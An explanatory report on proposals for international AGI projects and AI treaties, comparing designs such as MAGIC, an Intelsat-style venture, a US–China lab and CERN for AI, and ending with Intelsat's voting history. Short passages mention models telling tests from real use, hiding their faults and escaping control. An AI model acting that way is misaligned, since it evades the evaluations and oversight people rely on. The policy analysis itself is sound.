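# International AGI Projects and Treaties on Advanced AI

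## What an international AGI project and an AI treaty are

In an international AGI project, several governments jointly sponsor and oversee an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). A treaty on advanced AI is a written agreement in which states accept duties, such as reporting their largest AI projects or keeping models below a certain size. The two are often combined, because governments need a treaty to set up a joint project and because plans for such a project generally have its members promise not to build AGI elsewhere. A government could still want one without the other.

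Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people can. Definitions vary, sometimes within one organisation. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, from the research group Forethought, defines AGI as a system that performs as well as the most capable humans at such work. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets a higher bar by requiring the system to do essentially all economically useful tasks, not just mental ones, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. A treaty clause that takes effect "when AGI arrives" could take effect years apart under the two definitions. Forethought's draft treaty has a committee of experts decide, if necessary, whether AGI has arrived.

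Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. It comes up in these proposals because an AGI could do AI research and help build a better system, which could then do better research. Writers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows how fast it would happen. As an illustration, Forethought mentions algorithms becoming a hundred thousand times more efficient within a year.

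### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Very few organisations can make one. Belfield (2024) estimated in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international rules could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how these models are made. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed the data to a neural network, a program made of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and an algorithm adjusts those strengths when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones,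 and then build it into a product such as a chatbot. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The connection strengths are called the model weights, and the whole effort produces a very large file of these numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. A thief who copies the file therefore gets the model without paying to develop it. Once a developer publishes the file, it cannot be retracted.

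Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to Belfield, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2×10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 about 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Belfield thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. It would need about 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses, and tens of millions of H100-equivalents. (The H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, used as a unit for counting mixed stocks of chips.) Equipment on that scale is hard to hide, which is why so many proposals regulate AI through its hardware.

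The usual tool is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Regulators would rather tie rules to what a model can do, but they often learn that only after training, so they use training compute as a proxy. In 2024 the common threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed it in 2025, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on the legal blog Inside Privacy. Belfield expected the threshold to rise over time for this reason. A harder problem is that training compute predicts ability less well than it did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer during use, and compute during use does not count towards the threshold. The report adds that developers can now spread training over several data centres, which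 makes them less dependent on one huge site. Belfield had already conceded that such advances would make the hardware-based schemes much less attractive.

### How a state's promise comes to bind a company

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever the document is called. It also defines an international organisation as an intergovernmental one. The members of such an organisation are states, which normally create it by treaty. Parties to a treaty in force must carry it out in good faith and may not use their national law to justify failing to do so. A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it, so a treaty among the United States and its allies would not legally bind China. Any pressure on outsiders would have to come through other means, such as trade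 or the supply of chips.

But the organisations that train frontier models are companies, and companies do not sign treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention faced the same difficulty, since private firms can make the chemicals it forbids. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VII National Implementation Measures* describes the solution. Each member state must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty prohibits the state itself from doing, and must back the prohibition with criminal law. It must also set up a National Authority to deal with the treaty's international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under an OPCW checklist for legislators, the state licenses the plants that make the most tightly controlled chemicals, and the law obliges firms to report what the National Authority needs for its declarations.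 The OPCW notes elsewhere that a state may have to do very little or a great deal, depending on factors such as its existing laws and the size of its chemical industry.

An AI treaty could copy this mechanism. Suppose states agree that nobody may train a model above some compute threshold without giving notice. Each member then passes a statute that makes an unreported training run a crime. The developer and the owner of the data centre report to a national office, which passes the declaration on to the international body. If a company cheats, its own government prosecutes it, and the other states raise the matter with that government. Where a treaty needs a statute to take effect at home and parliament never passes one, the state is in breach of the treaty, but companies remain free to train without giving notice.

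The chemical clause also has a gap that would matter more for AI. It extends each state's criminal law to its citizens' actions abroad but not to its companies'. An AI developer can rent a data centre in another country, so a treaty that copied the clause word for word might cover the developer's engineers who are citizens of a member state but not the company itself.

### Building together, watching each other, holding back

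Proposals often combine three aims: building AGI jointly, monitoring each other's development of it, and jointly holding back. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a July 2023 paper by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, lists developing frontier AI, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips as separate jobs among eight for international bodies. Belfield likewise divides the work among four institutions. National regulators would check companies, an international agency would check the regulators, a chip agreement would deny advanced chips to states outside the system, and a joint project of the United States and its allies would do the frontier training.

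In practice, too, states can pursue some of these aims without the others. Two rivals could admit each other's inspectors and go on building at full speed. A group of states could build together but leave everyone else free to compete, which would add another competitor to the race. Holding back is the least independent of the three aims, because few governments would stop building based only on a rival's promise to do the same.

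The case for holding back rests mostly on two dangers, loss of control and misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The report judged that systems at the time could not yet do this, but its evidence ends before December 2025 and models have improved a good deal since. It also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed until after release. As for misuse, an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Ho and colleagues explain that this calls for international action because a product that one country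 allows can do harm in all the others, so national rules may fail to protect even the country that makes them.

Monitoring is meant to reduce suspicion between states, which could even lead to war. A state that could see its rival's projects would have less reason to assume the worst. Governments already hear that regulation will make them lose their lead, and Ho and colleagues expect this pressure to grow as the potential gains grow. Forethought says other countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war if the United States tried to build AGI alone.

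The argument for building AGI together is mainly about power and less about money. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) claims that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. If so, it matters a great deal whether one country or several direct it. Ho and colleagues make the economic argument that frontier companies may neglect the needs of poorer countries and that the profits may go mostly to rich ones.

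Which arrangement makes sense depends largely on which of these fears a reader finds most serious. Someone who worries only about loss of control can be content with a limit and good inspections, and does not need a joint laboratory. For someone who worries about domination by one state, a limit only postpones the problem, because it leaves open who builds AGI once the limit lifts. Ho and colleagues were cautious about the joint laboratory. In their table of what would help with geopolitical risk, they marked monitoring and control of inputs "yes" and joint development of frontier AI "maybe".

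### The alternatives

Forethought compares an international AGI project with a project run by the US government alone, regulated private development, and a global project under the United Nations. The main advantage over a US project is that several governments can restrain one another, which lowers the risk that somebody uses AGI to set up a dictatorship, but an international project would be more bureaucratic and probably easier to spy on. It has a better chance than private development of securing a monopoly and so ending the race to build AGI, but it risks concentrating power and slowing innovation. A UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but Forethought thinks it is less feasible. Forethought tentatively prefers the international project, and presents most of this work as unfinished research that it does not plan to continue.

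In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) defends a version of the private route. One or more companies would build AGI under government regulation and sell voting shares to investors worldwide, including governments that are rivals of the host country. His reasons are mostly practical. Property and company law already exists and is well tested, while a new international body would take time to negotiate and would have to keep secrets with staff from perhaps nearly 200 countries. He also argues that private ownership would be less exclusive than it sounds. A national project in the United States would exclude 95.8% of the world's people, so even if all Americans shared in it equally, it would score about 0.96 on the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has an equal share and 1 means one person has everything. Bostrom estimates that world stock ownership scores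 0.90 to 0.92.

That is a narrow margin, and the index measures only ownership. In Bostrom's model, the host government can still forbid a product or stop the development of more advanced models, and no foreign shareholder has comparable power. He accepts that rivals with the means might continue their own projects even after investing, but argues that they would have stronger reasons to do so if the United States built AGI as a closed national project.

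### From the atomic plans to 2026

Proposals to put a dangerous technology under international control are older than AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes how, between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed proposals of this kind that would normally have seemed naive. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt, and official American plans followed, including the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. Under these plans, nations would have handed atomic technology to an international organisation that controlled the raw materials and alone carried out the dangerous work. The plans thus combined development, monitoring and restraint in a single scheme. The later nuclear order separated them, so that states run their own reactors, a treaty limits the spread of weapons, and an agency carries out inspections.

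The AI proposals of 2023 mostly took the later order as their model. OpenAI's leaders suggested an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, sketched four possible institutions. The one with the most ambitious monitoring role would set safety standards and perhaps check compliance. The idea of a joint project to build the most advanced systems became more prominent in 2024 with Belfield's proposal for a partnership among allies. Forethought's January 2026 series described such a project in more detail. It also raised the idea of a convention that would begin once AI passed defined levels of ability. The United States would pause frontier development for one month and convene other nations to draft treaties.

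Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ. The selection may have favored this conclusion, because the review covered only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, whose writers presumably thought the comparison worthwhile. Still, the uses Hatz identifies are real. Nuclear strategy provides terms for discussing deterrence and stability between rivals. Its failures show, for instance, that a plan that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to the others. The plans of the 1940s also show that leaders can seriously consider radical measures, at least briefly after a shock.

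The nuclear comparison misleads when people treat it as a blueprint. A nuclear weapon is one kind of weapon, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy, so most of the scholars in the review reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole. States controlled nuclear technology from early on, while private firms lead in AI. Software is also harder to inspect than uranium. Supporters of hardware controls reply that chips are to AI what uranium is to nuclear weapons, and the AI supply chain is often more concentrated. Belfield counts one to three companies at many of its steps, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list. But chips give off no radiation for a detector to find, and the release of model weights, which lets others use a finished system without repeating the work, has no nuclear equivalent. A permanent limit on computation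 would also become less effective over time, because Ho and colleagues find that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A kilogram of enriched uranium is as useful to a bomb-maker today as it was in 1945, but the same amount of computation can train a more capable model each year.

The politics also differ. After Hiroshima, no government could doubt what an atomic bomb did, yet the nuclear plans still failed. Several works in Hatz's review note that there is no similar agreement about the dangers of AI.

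## Designs for a joint project

Plans for building AGI jointly differ in who does the work, who pays, whether outsiders may also build it, and what members get. The choice about outsiders shapes the others. A project that lets outsiders build AGI has to move faster than they do, which is enormously expensive. Banning them would let the project go slowly, but only if nearly every capable government enforced the ban.

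### One developer and a ban on the rest

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the strictest design. A treaty would set up one highly secure laboratory, the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everywhere else, the signatories would outlaw training runs above a suggested threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Cloud companies would do much of the enforcement, since they already track the size of their customers' jobs. Member states would support the laboratory, but the paper gives no budget and leaves aside whether governments could ever agree to the scheme.

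The laboratory would start from models of roughly GPT-4's ability and try to rebuild them so that researchers could prove them safe. It would move to a slightly more capable model only after succeeding, and would otherwise stop until somebody had a better idea. All signatories would share the first products, which would be scientific results from narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. General-purpose systems would follow only if the laboratory judged them safe. Hausenloy and colleagues want broad membership in the ban but a small, vetted staff, so most members would never see the research itself. They acknowledge that success could be dangerous, because a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model could leak and others could then apply it to the largest models.

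*Taking control* (2023) also proposes that MAGIC prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally. As the world's only legal developer, MAGIC would then help police its potential competitors, which would give it an interest in interpreting the ban broadly.

The exemption for MAGIC is hard to reconcile with the reason for the ban. States would cap training because nobody knows how to build a system above the cap safely, and an international staff does not change that. If the cap is low enough that crossing it is harmless, governments will want to cross it for their own projects and will resent that only one laboratory may. If crossing it could be fatal, an AI that escapes from a consortium does as much harm as one that escapes from a company. The exemption also makes the ban harder to defend to the public, who may accept a ban that applies to everyone but not one that exempts a chosen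 few.

Supporters can answer that much of the danger comes from haste. A company that stops to test a worrying model loses ground to its competitors, whereas MAGIC would have no competitors. Forethought makes the same point about its own design, and thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be very valuable. Extra time helps when a model's faults show up in tests and can be fixed within months. It is worth much less when a model can hide its faults, and safety would then depend on MAGIC's rule of stopping unless it has proof of safety. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they lack substantial evidence for the safer architectures they have in mind. MAGIC might therefore build nothing new for years if it kept the rule, and would in effect be a ban combined with a research institute. Relaxing the rule would leave it little safer than a careful company.

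### A commercial venture

Forethought's design also bans outside development, but it would start by building faster. It takes its name, Intelsat for AGI, from the intergovernmental consortium that built a worldwide satellite network. Forethought expects AGI to have mainly commercial uses, so a government-owned business would be a better model than the Manhattan Project or a physics laboratory.

The United States and eight allies would found the venture with the eventual aim of building superintelligence. The United States would hold a narrow majority of the votes. The venture would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to train its models, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would buy shares, expecting a return, and would ban frontier training outside the project. Non-members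 that stopped their own frontier training would get cheap, restricted access to the models and a share of the equity, while those that refused would lose their AI-related trade with members.

Larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for a developer with enough of a lead to stop and start at will. If the exemption objection counts against MAGIC, it counts more against the Intelsat venture, which would begin by outspending everybody rather than with models that already exist. The commercial design is probably more likely to be adopted, though, because companies would keep their staff and get paid, and governments would get an asset for their money. Bostrom doubts that this would satisfy the companies, because they may find contract work for an international body less attractive than running their own AGI projects.

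### The United States and its allies

Belfield's partnership would come close to a monopoly without banning competitors. The American government would lead, allied governments would share the cost, and firms such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI would join as partners. He thinks nationalisation is very unlikely, because buying the companies could cost trillions and their investors are already willing to put in tens of billions. He models the partnership on the F-35 fighter, which an American contractor builds with subcontractors from allied countries, though he notes that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

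The partnership would begin with a pilot. Members would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because other buyers will already have taken the current one. They would then build a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model, testing its safety before, during and after training. If the pilot went well, they would repeat this with each new generation of chips, every year or two. The partnership would limit outsiders' access to the newest chips only later. Chipmakers would sell these first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, which would pass them on once it had moved to the next generation. Companies could legally stay out, but their chips would be a generation behind. Members would either use the finished model over the internet, or licensed organisations in each country would receive the weights and adapt them.

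Belfield ranked this design against private and purely national projects on seven qualities. It came first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his judgments, and some look different from China's perspective. He rates the allied project the most peaceful option because a coalition would struggle to plan a surprise attack in secret. But China, which he excludes for fear of espionage, would see its main rivals pool their chips and tighten the controls that keep it behind. He expects China to object and suggests reassuring it with inspections and edited test results.

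### One laboratory for two rivals

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the United States and China develop AI in the same laboratory, an idea that Belfield had called neither feasible nor desirable. Goldstein and Salib argue that a state falling behind in a race for decisive military technology has a reason to attack before the leader finishes. Disarmament, the remedy for nuclear weapons, would require too great a sacrifice, because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth. Because a model is software, however, the leader can share a copy for almost nothing. If both states always have the best model, neither can use it to dominate the other. But each would suspect the other of sharing an inferior model and keeping a better one.

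A joint laboratory would ease that suspicion if it were clearly the best in the world. Goldstein and Salib imagine merging a leading developer from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, with both governments directing their AI spending to the merged laboratory. It would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since even the best model is of little use to a state without chips.

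Goldstein and Salib's plan does not ban other laboratories. Researchers from both countries would learn how the best model works, and either government could use their knowledge to train a slightly better one at home. Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between the two sides, because both need to advance together. But a leak into a secret national project would bring back the suspicion that the joint project is meant to remove. They offer no way to detect a secret project, which would require inspections outside the joint laboratory.

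### CERN for AI

European governments founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to do research on a scale that none of them could afford alone. The member states fund it, and each has one vote on its council. Advocates now use the label "CERN for AI" for quite different proposals. Some want a public institute for safety research, and others want Europe to train advanced models itself.

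The British think tank Chatham House examined the idea of a joint safety institute. Such an institute could supply shared tests, auditing tools and other things that companies have little reason to provide. But it would probably not own the most capable models, so it would have to study those of companies. The companies would remain free to build models, and they could withhold information from the institute unless the law required them to share it. Each copy of a model they gave the institute would also be another copy that could be stolen.

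*Building CERN for AI*, by the European think tank CFG, is a plan for the more ambitious version. CFG estimates that it would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. Most of the money would come from the EU, member countries and private partners, with some later income from licences and renting out computers. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join. One part of the institution would copy ARPA, the American defence research agency, by paying outside teams to pursue risky ideas. In-house staff would do the work that needs secrecy or close collaboration. CFG wants the laboratory to be able to train the world's most advanced systems one day, though not necessarily at the start. The plan would not ban others from building such systems. The laboratory's early work would be researching how to make AI reliable, scaling up the methods that worked, and developing applications for industry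 and government.

Particle physics has little military use, so CERN can include adversaries at modest risk. Belfield considers this the serious flaw in comparing a joint AI project to CERN, because a frontier model is a strategic asset that foreign spies will want. To address this, CFG proposes separating open work from sensitive work and admitting members in tiers. Bostrom is less hopeful and expects theft to be hard to prevent even among allies.

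### The bridge powers' partnership

Belfield also suggested that if the United States shut its allies out, they might be able to support a separate project with Dutch and East Asian chip suppliers, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from France, Canada and Scandinavia. He thought this option was clearly second best and useful mainly as a bargaining threat. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes a project of this kind its main plan. The prospective members are "bridge powers", meaning mid-sized economies outside the United States and China with real AI capacity.

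Their main argument is that depending on a foreign supplier is dangerous, because the supplier can cut off service, copy sensitive data or raise the price. Events have since supported this argument. According to Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, the US government used export controls in June 2026 to force a shutdown of Fable 5, then the leading model, for domestic cybersecurity reasons. Allies also lost access, although they were not the target.

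Under the plan, members would contribute money, computers, data or people to a few core facilities and would probably receive licences to the resulting models. Other developers could carry on as before. Sharing makes economic sense because training a model costs the same however many people later use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the argument, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies, so countries can split the cost of the writing and then each print their own.

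A joint project would have a smaller supply of researchers than the blueprint suggests. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China. That count includes people from those countries who now work in California and would need a reason to leave. Leicht estimates pay of $5–8 million a year for each member of a 150-person senior research group.

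Computing power is the larger obstacle. In October 2025 the United States had about 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, China 231,000, and the G7 without the United States 79,000, according to data from the research group Epoch AI. The American figure is nearly fourteen times that of the other six G7 countries together. (It also shows what Goldstein and Salib are asking for: an equal split of everything in the count between the two superpowers would move about 424,000 H100-equivalents to China.)

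The figure of 79,000 chips is a rough guide to what a partnership could use. It leaves out possible members such as South Korea, the Netherlands and Australia, so a real coalition might start with more. But much of the equipment already has owners and users. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips, equal to almost a third of the figure, and scientists need it for other work. It is also harder to train one model on computers spread across several countries. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train that way.

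The EU plans to open five "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each, by 2027. If all five opened on time and served the partnership, the total would rise to about 579,000, a little over half of what the United States already had in 2025. American firms would sell most of the chips, and the US government could block the sales. Leicht suggests that a coalition could threaten in return to withhold the European machines that chipmakers need. He considers this highly risky because it uses up one of the coalition's best sources of leverage.

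### From $6.6 billion to $1 trillion

Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's plan, expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If he is right, few coalitions could afford to compete.

The lower projection starts with an estimate of $480 million for Grok-4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and multiplies it by 2.4 each year, the growth rate from 2016 to 2024. A second series starts with the $3 billion that xAI spent on the hardware behind Grok-3 and multiplies it by 1.9 each year. The last row below extends both series at the same rates.

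| Year | Leading training run | Leading computer cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |
| 2030 (extended) | $38 billion | $74 billion |

Two more years of growth thus bring the cost of a training run to $38 billion, which is still about 26 times less than Forethought's $1 trillion. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how the costs are counted. The projected cost of a run includes only its share of the chips' working life, while a cluster's cost is the full purchase price, which Belfield puts at around ten times as much. Forethought gives no calculation for the $1 trillion, but the figure matches forecasts for clusters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a cluster of more than $1 trillion by 2030. Belfield's range for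 a cluster in that year goes up to $1 trillion, while his range for a run is only $10–100 billion.

The remaining difference is about growth. For a cluster to go from $3 billion to $1 trillion in five years, its price would have to multiply by 3.2 every year, instead of by 1.9 as in the lower series. Nobody can know that rate in advance, but the lower series already looks too low. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent xAI's Colossus cluster, while the projected purchase price of the leading cluster of 2026 is $5.7 billion. Rent also covers electricity and the owner's profit, but these are unlikely to explain a difference of that size. Abecassis and colleagues repeat Epoch AI's warning to treat the figures with caution.

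The cost of one training run is a poor guide to a laboratory's budget, because developers also pay for experiments, failed attempts, staff, and AI agents that write much of their code. Leicht estimates that a whole bridge-power project would cost about $500 billion over four years, or 75 times the projected cost of the 2028 training run. Of this, $275–300 billion would go on three million Nvidia Blackwell chips and the data centres to house them, $65 billion on staff, and $80 billion on energy subsidies, payments to host regions and similar measures to maintain voters' support. Leicht says that his computing figures could be far off and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude. Even at half the estimated cost, the project would need far more than the €20 billion or so in EU commitments that Abecassis and colleagues count towards it.

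They have two replies. The first is that spending is not the only thing that matters, since the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came close to the frontier for much less. Leicht answers that the famous low figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run. The second reply is that a partnership that fell short would still leave its members with better researchers, data and infrastructure. Leicht thinks a model some months behind the frontier is useless in the one situation that would justify the expense, when the United States withholds its best systems. If the United States does not withhold them, importing them is cheaper. Leicht's argument seems too strong as a general rule, because a government might reasonably pay for a weaker model that nobody else can switch off. But it is a fair test of the blueprint, which promises frontier models.

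### What governments had funded by December 2026

No partnership on this scale exists. The closest is a European laboratory that seven countries, including France, launched in Paris on 2 December 2026 with the European Commission's support. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a public-private venture with more than €1 billion in initial funding, expected to open in the second quarter of 2027. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a machine-written news summary, adds that the laboratory will be open and non-profit and will have 100 million hours of chip time a year.

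That allowance equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. If they match the H100 and run at 40% of their top speed, they would provide roughly 1.4×10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A training run that used all of it would be only slightly larger than 10²⁶ FLOP, a level the biggest runs probably passed in 2025. The initial funding is about 3% of what CFG estimated a CERN for AI would need over three years.

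The founders seem to know this, because the laboratory will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, instead of copying what the leaders do at a smaller scale. Abecassis and colleagues recommend this sort of bet. It could succeed, but Leicht points out that a richer company might well find the same idea first.

Other plans announced in Europe that autumn were less like a joint AI developer. CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) reports a plan to invest in quantum computing as well as AI. The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France* (2026) describes an AI defence centre that aims to share good practice, anticipate advances and develop practical solutions.

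### A laboratory or an inspectorate

People whose main worry is catastrophe have reason to be unhappy with a new laboratory that chases the leaders, because it adds a developer and does little to restrain the existing ones. Merging all the leading companies under a pause would do far more for safety, but no government is close to arranging it. On this view, the world lacks enforcement more than research, and ministers who spend their time on a laboratory are neglecting the treaty and inspectorate that could provide enforcement. An inspectorate has some support. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported in September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body.

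Belfield wants both a joint project and an inspectorate, and sees no conflict because the project could be the first place that inspectors visit. Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries with their own frontier model would have more influence when others write the rules, but €1 billion is not enough to build one. A stronger argument is that inspectors need to understand large models and public laboratories are a good place to learn, though a laboratory can train inspectors without competing with OpenAI. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), which offers about $10 million in grants, suggests that middle powers act as independent evaluators and as neutral parties who verify agreements, roles that cost far less than a frontier project.

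The objection is therefore strong against a European catch-up laboratory if the aim is safety. It is weaker if the aim is independence from American suppliers, because no inspectorate provides that. It is also weaker against MAGIC, which includes the ban that the critics want.

### Shares instead of a treaty

Bostrom's "open global investment" plan, in which regulated companies sell voting shares worldwide, is the main alternative to all these designs because it needs no joint laboratory. The plan could involve several companies or just one. If there were one, the host country could restrict competitors' access to chips and suspend competition law so that the chosen company could buy them. Investors would supply most of the money, which many governments could not afford to do. Shareholders would receive the profits, and customers would buy the products.

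Bostrom offers this as a comparison and says he is not highly convinced of it. He cites the practical advantages of existing company law and points out that neither a CERN nor an Intelsat for AGI would stop competitors unless states also agreed to a ban. The original Intelsat did not prevent the Soviet Union from setting up a rival network.

The weaknesses are serious, and Bostrom concedes several of them. The host government would be tempted to seize an enormously profitable AGI company. Defence contractors protect themselves partly by employing people in many politicians' districts, but an AGI company may create few jobs and be blamed for destroying many. He suggests public pledges, data centres abroad and influential foreign shareholders as protection. But he also thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI advanced rapidly, so the company and the government would have to work unusually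 closely, which would alarm those same foreign shareholders.

Most shareholders' votes may also carry little weight. Bostrom illustrates the model with three classes of share, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. If founders held 1% of all shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held the lowest class, the founders would have 91% of the votes. This is only an example, and Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely spread, but founders will bargain for a similar arrangement. Owning part of a company also does not give a country the use of its product. A foreign government that held Anthropic shares in June 2026 would still have lost access to Fable 5.

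Other countries may also prefer an intergovernmental project because an American company pays most of its tax to the United States, and because an official body would seem a more legitimate way to make decisions on this scale. Bostrom allows that China might close its own projects for a joint one but not for an American company, though he considers it unlikely at present that China would close them for either. Open investment is easily the quickest of these designs to start, but it would require foreigners to trust the United States more than any plan that gives them keys, vetoes or a laboratory of their own.

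| Design | Who builds | Who pays | May others build? | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One secure international laboratory | Member states; no budget given | No, above a compute threshold | Scientific results first; general systems only if judged safe |
| Intelsat for AGI | Existing companies under contract | Members and other investors, for shares | No frontier training in member states; others lose trade if they continue | AGI, then superintelligence |
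| US-led allied partnership | US government, allies and companies | All three | Yes, but eventually with older chips | Frontier models for members, online or under licence |
| Joint US–China laboratory | A merger of leading American and Chinese developers | Both governments | Yes; the laboratory has to stay ahead | One base model in two national versions |
| CERN for AI, safety institute | Public researchers | Member states | Yes | Tests, auditing tools and safety research |
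| CERN for AI, CFG's plan | In-house staff and outside teams | EU, member states and companies; €30–35 billion over three years | Yes | Reliable AI, applications and perhaps frontier models later |
| Bridge powers' partnership | A few shared facilities | Members, in money or in kind; about $500 billion over four years on Leicht's estimate | Yes | Frontier models, probably under licence to members |
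| Open global investment | One or more companies | Mostly investors | Yes, unless the host government favours one company | Commercial products, profits and shareholder votes |

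## Who belongs, who owns and who votes

Forethought's commercial venture has unusually detailed rules on who may join and who decides, and many of them come from Intelsat, the satellite consortium that it copies. In both, each member state invests money in return for a share of the property and profits, and that share carries votes. This arrangement appeals to whoever can pay most. It also makes control depend on details that negotiators may overlook, such as whether shares without votes still count towards the total.

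### Intelsat from 1964 to 2001

Intelsat began in August 1964 under a temporary treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966). An annex gave each of the 19 founding investors a percentage, called a quota, which set how much it paid towards an estimated cost of $200 million, how much of the satellites it owned and how many votes it had. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Vatican City 0.05%. (Forethought's history of Intelsat puts the American share at 60.1%, but the 19 quotas add up to 100% only if it was 61%.) Investors with less than 1.5% had to join with others to get a seat on the governing committee.

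Votes were meant to follow use, and negotiators estimated future use from international telephone traffic. Forethought notes that they also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. A private company, Comsat, held the American quota, cast the American votes and managed the system. The US President appointed three of Comsat's fifteen directors.

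The committee tried to decide unanimously. When it failed, it could decide ordinary matters by a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could decide them alone. For fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the yes votes had to exceed the largest holder's own votes by at least 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the Americans also needed some European support. If sixty days passed without agreement on certain urgent matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. Those three countries held exactly that many at the start, so the Europeans could delay the system but not stop it.

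New members could not end the American majority either. Their quotas reduced everyone else's proportionally, but together they could never hold more than 17%, so the United States would keep at least 50.6% (61% × 0.83). In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. This is limited evidence that they agreed, because a country that knows it will lose a vote has little reason to insist on one.

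The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The treaty required the United States to call a conference on permanent terms, with the aim of bringing them into force by the start of 1970. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' bargaining position. Talks opened in February 1969, and a compromise offered by Japan and Australia became the basis for a draft. The new terms took effect only in February 1973. The old ones stayed in force until then, so the three-year delay did not reduce the number of votes the United States held.

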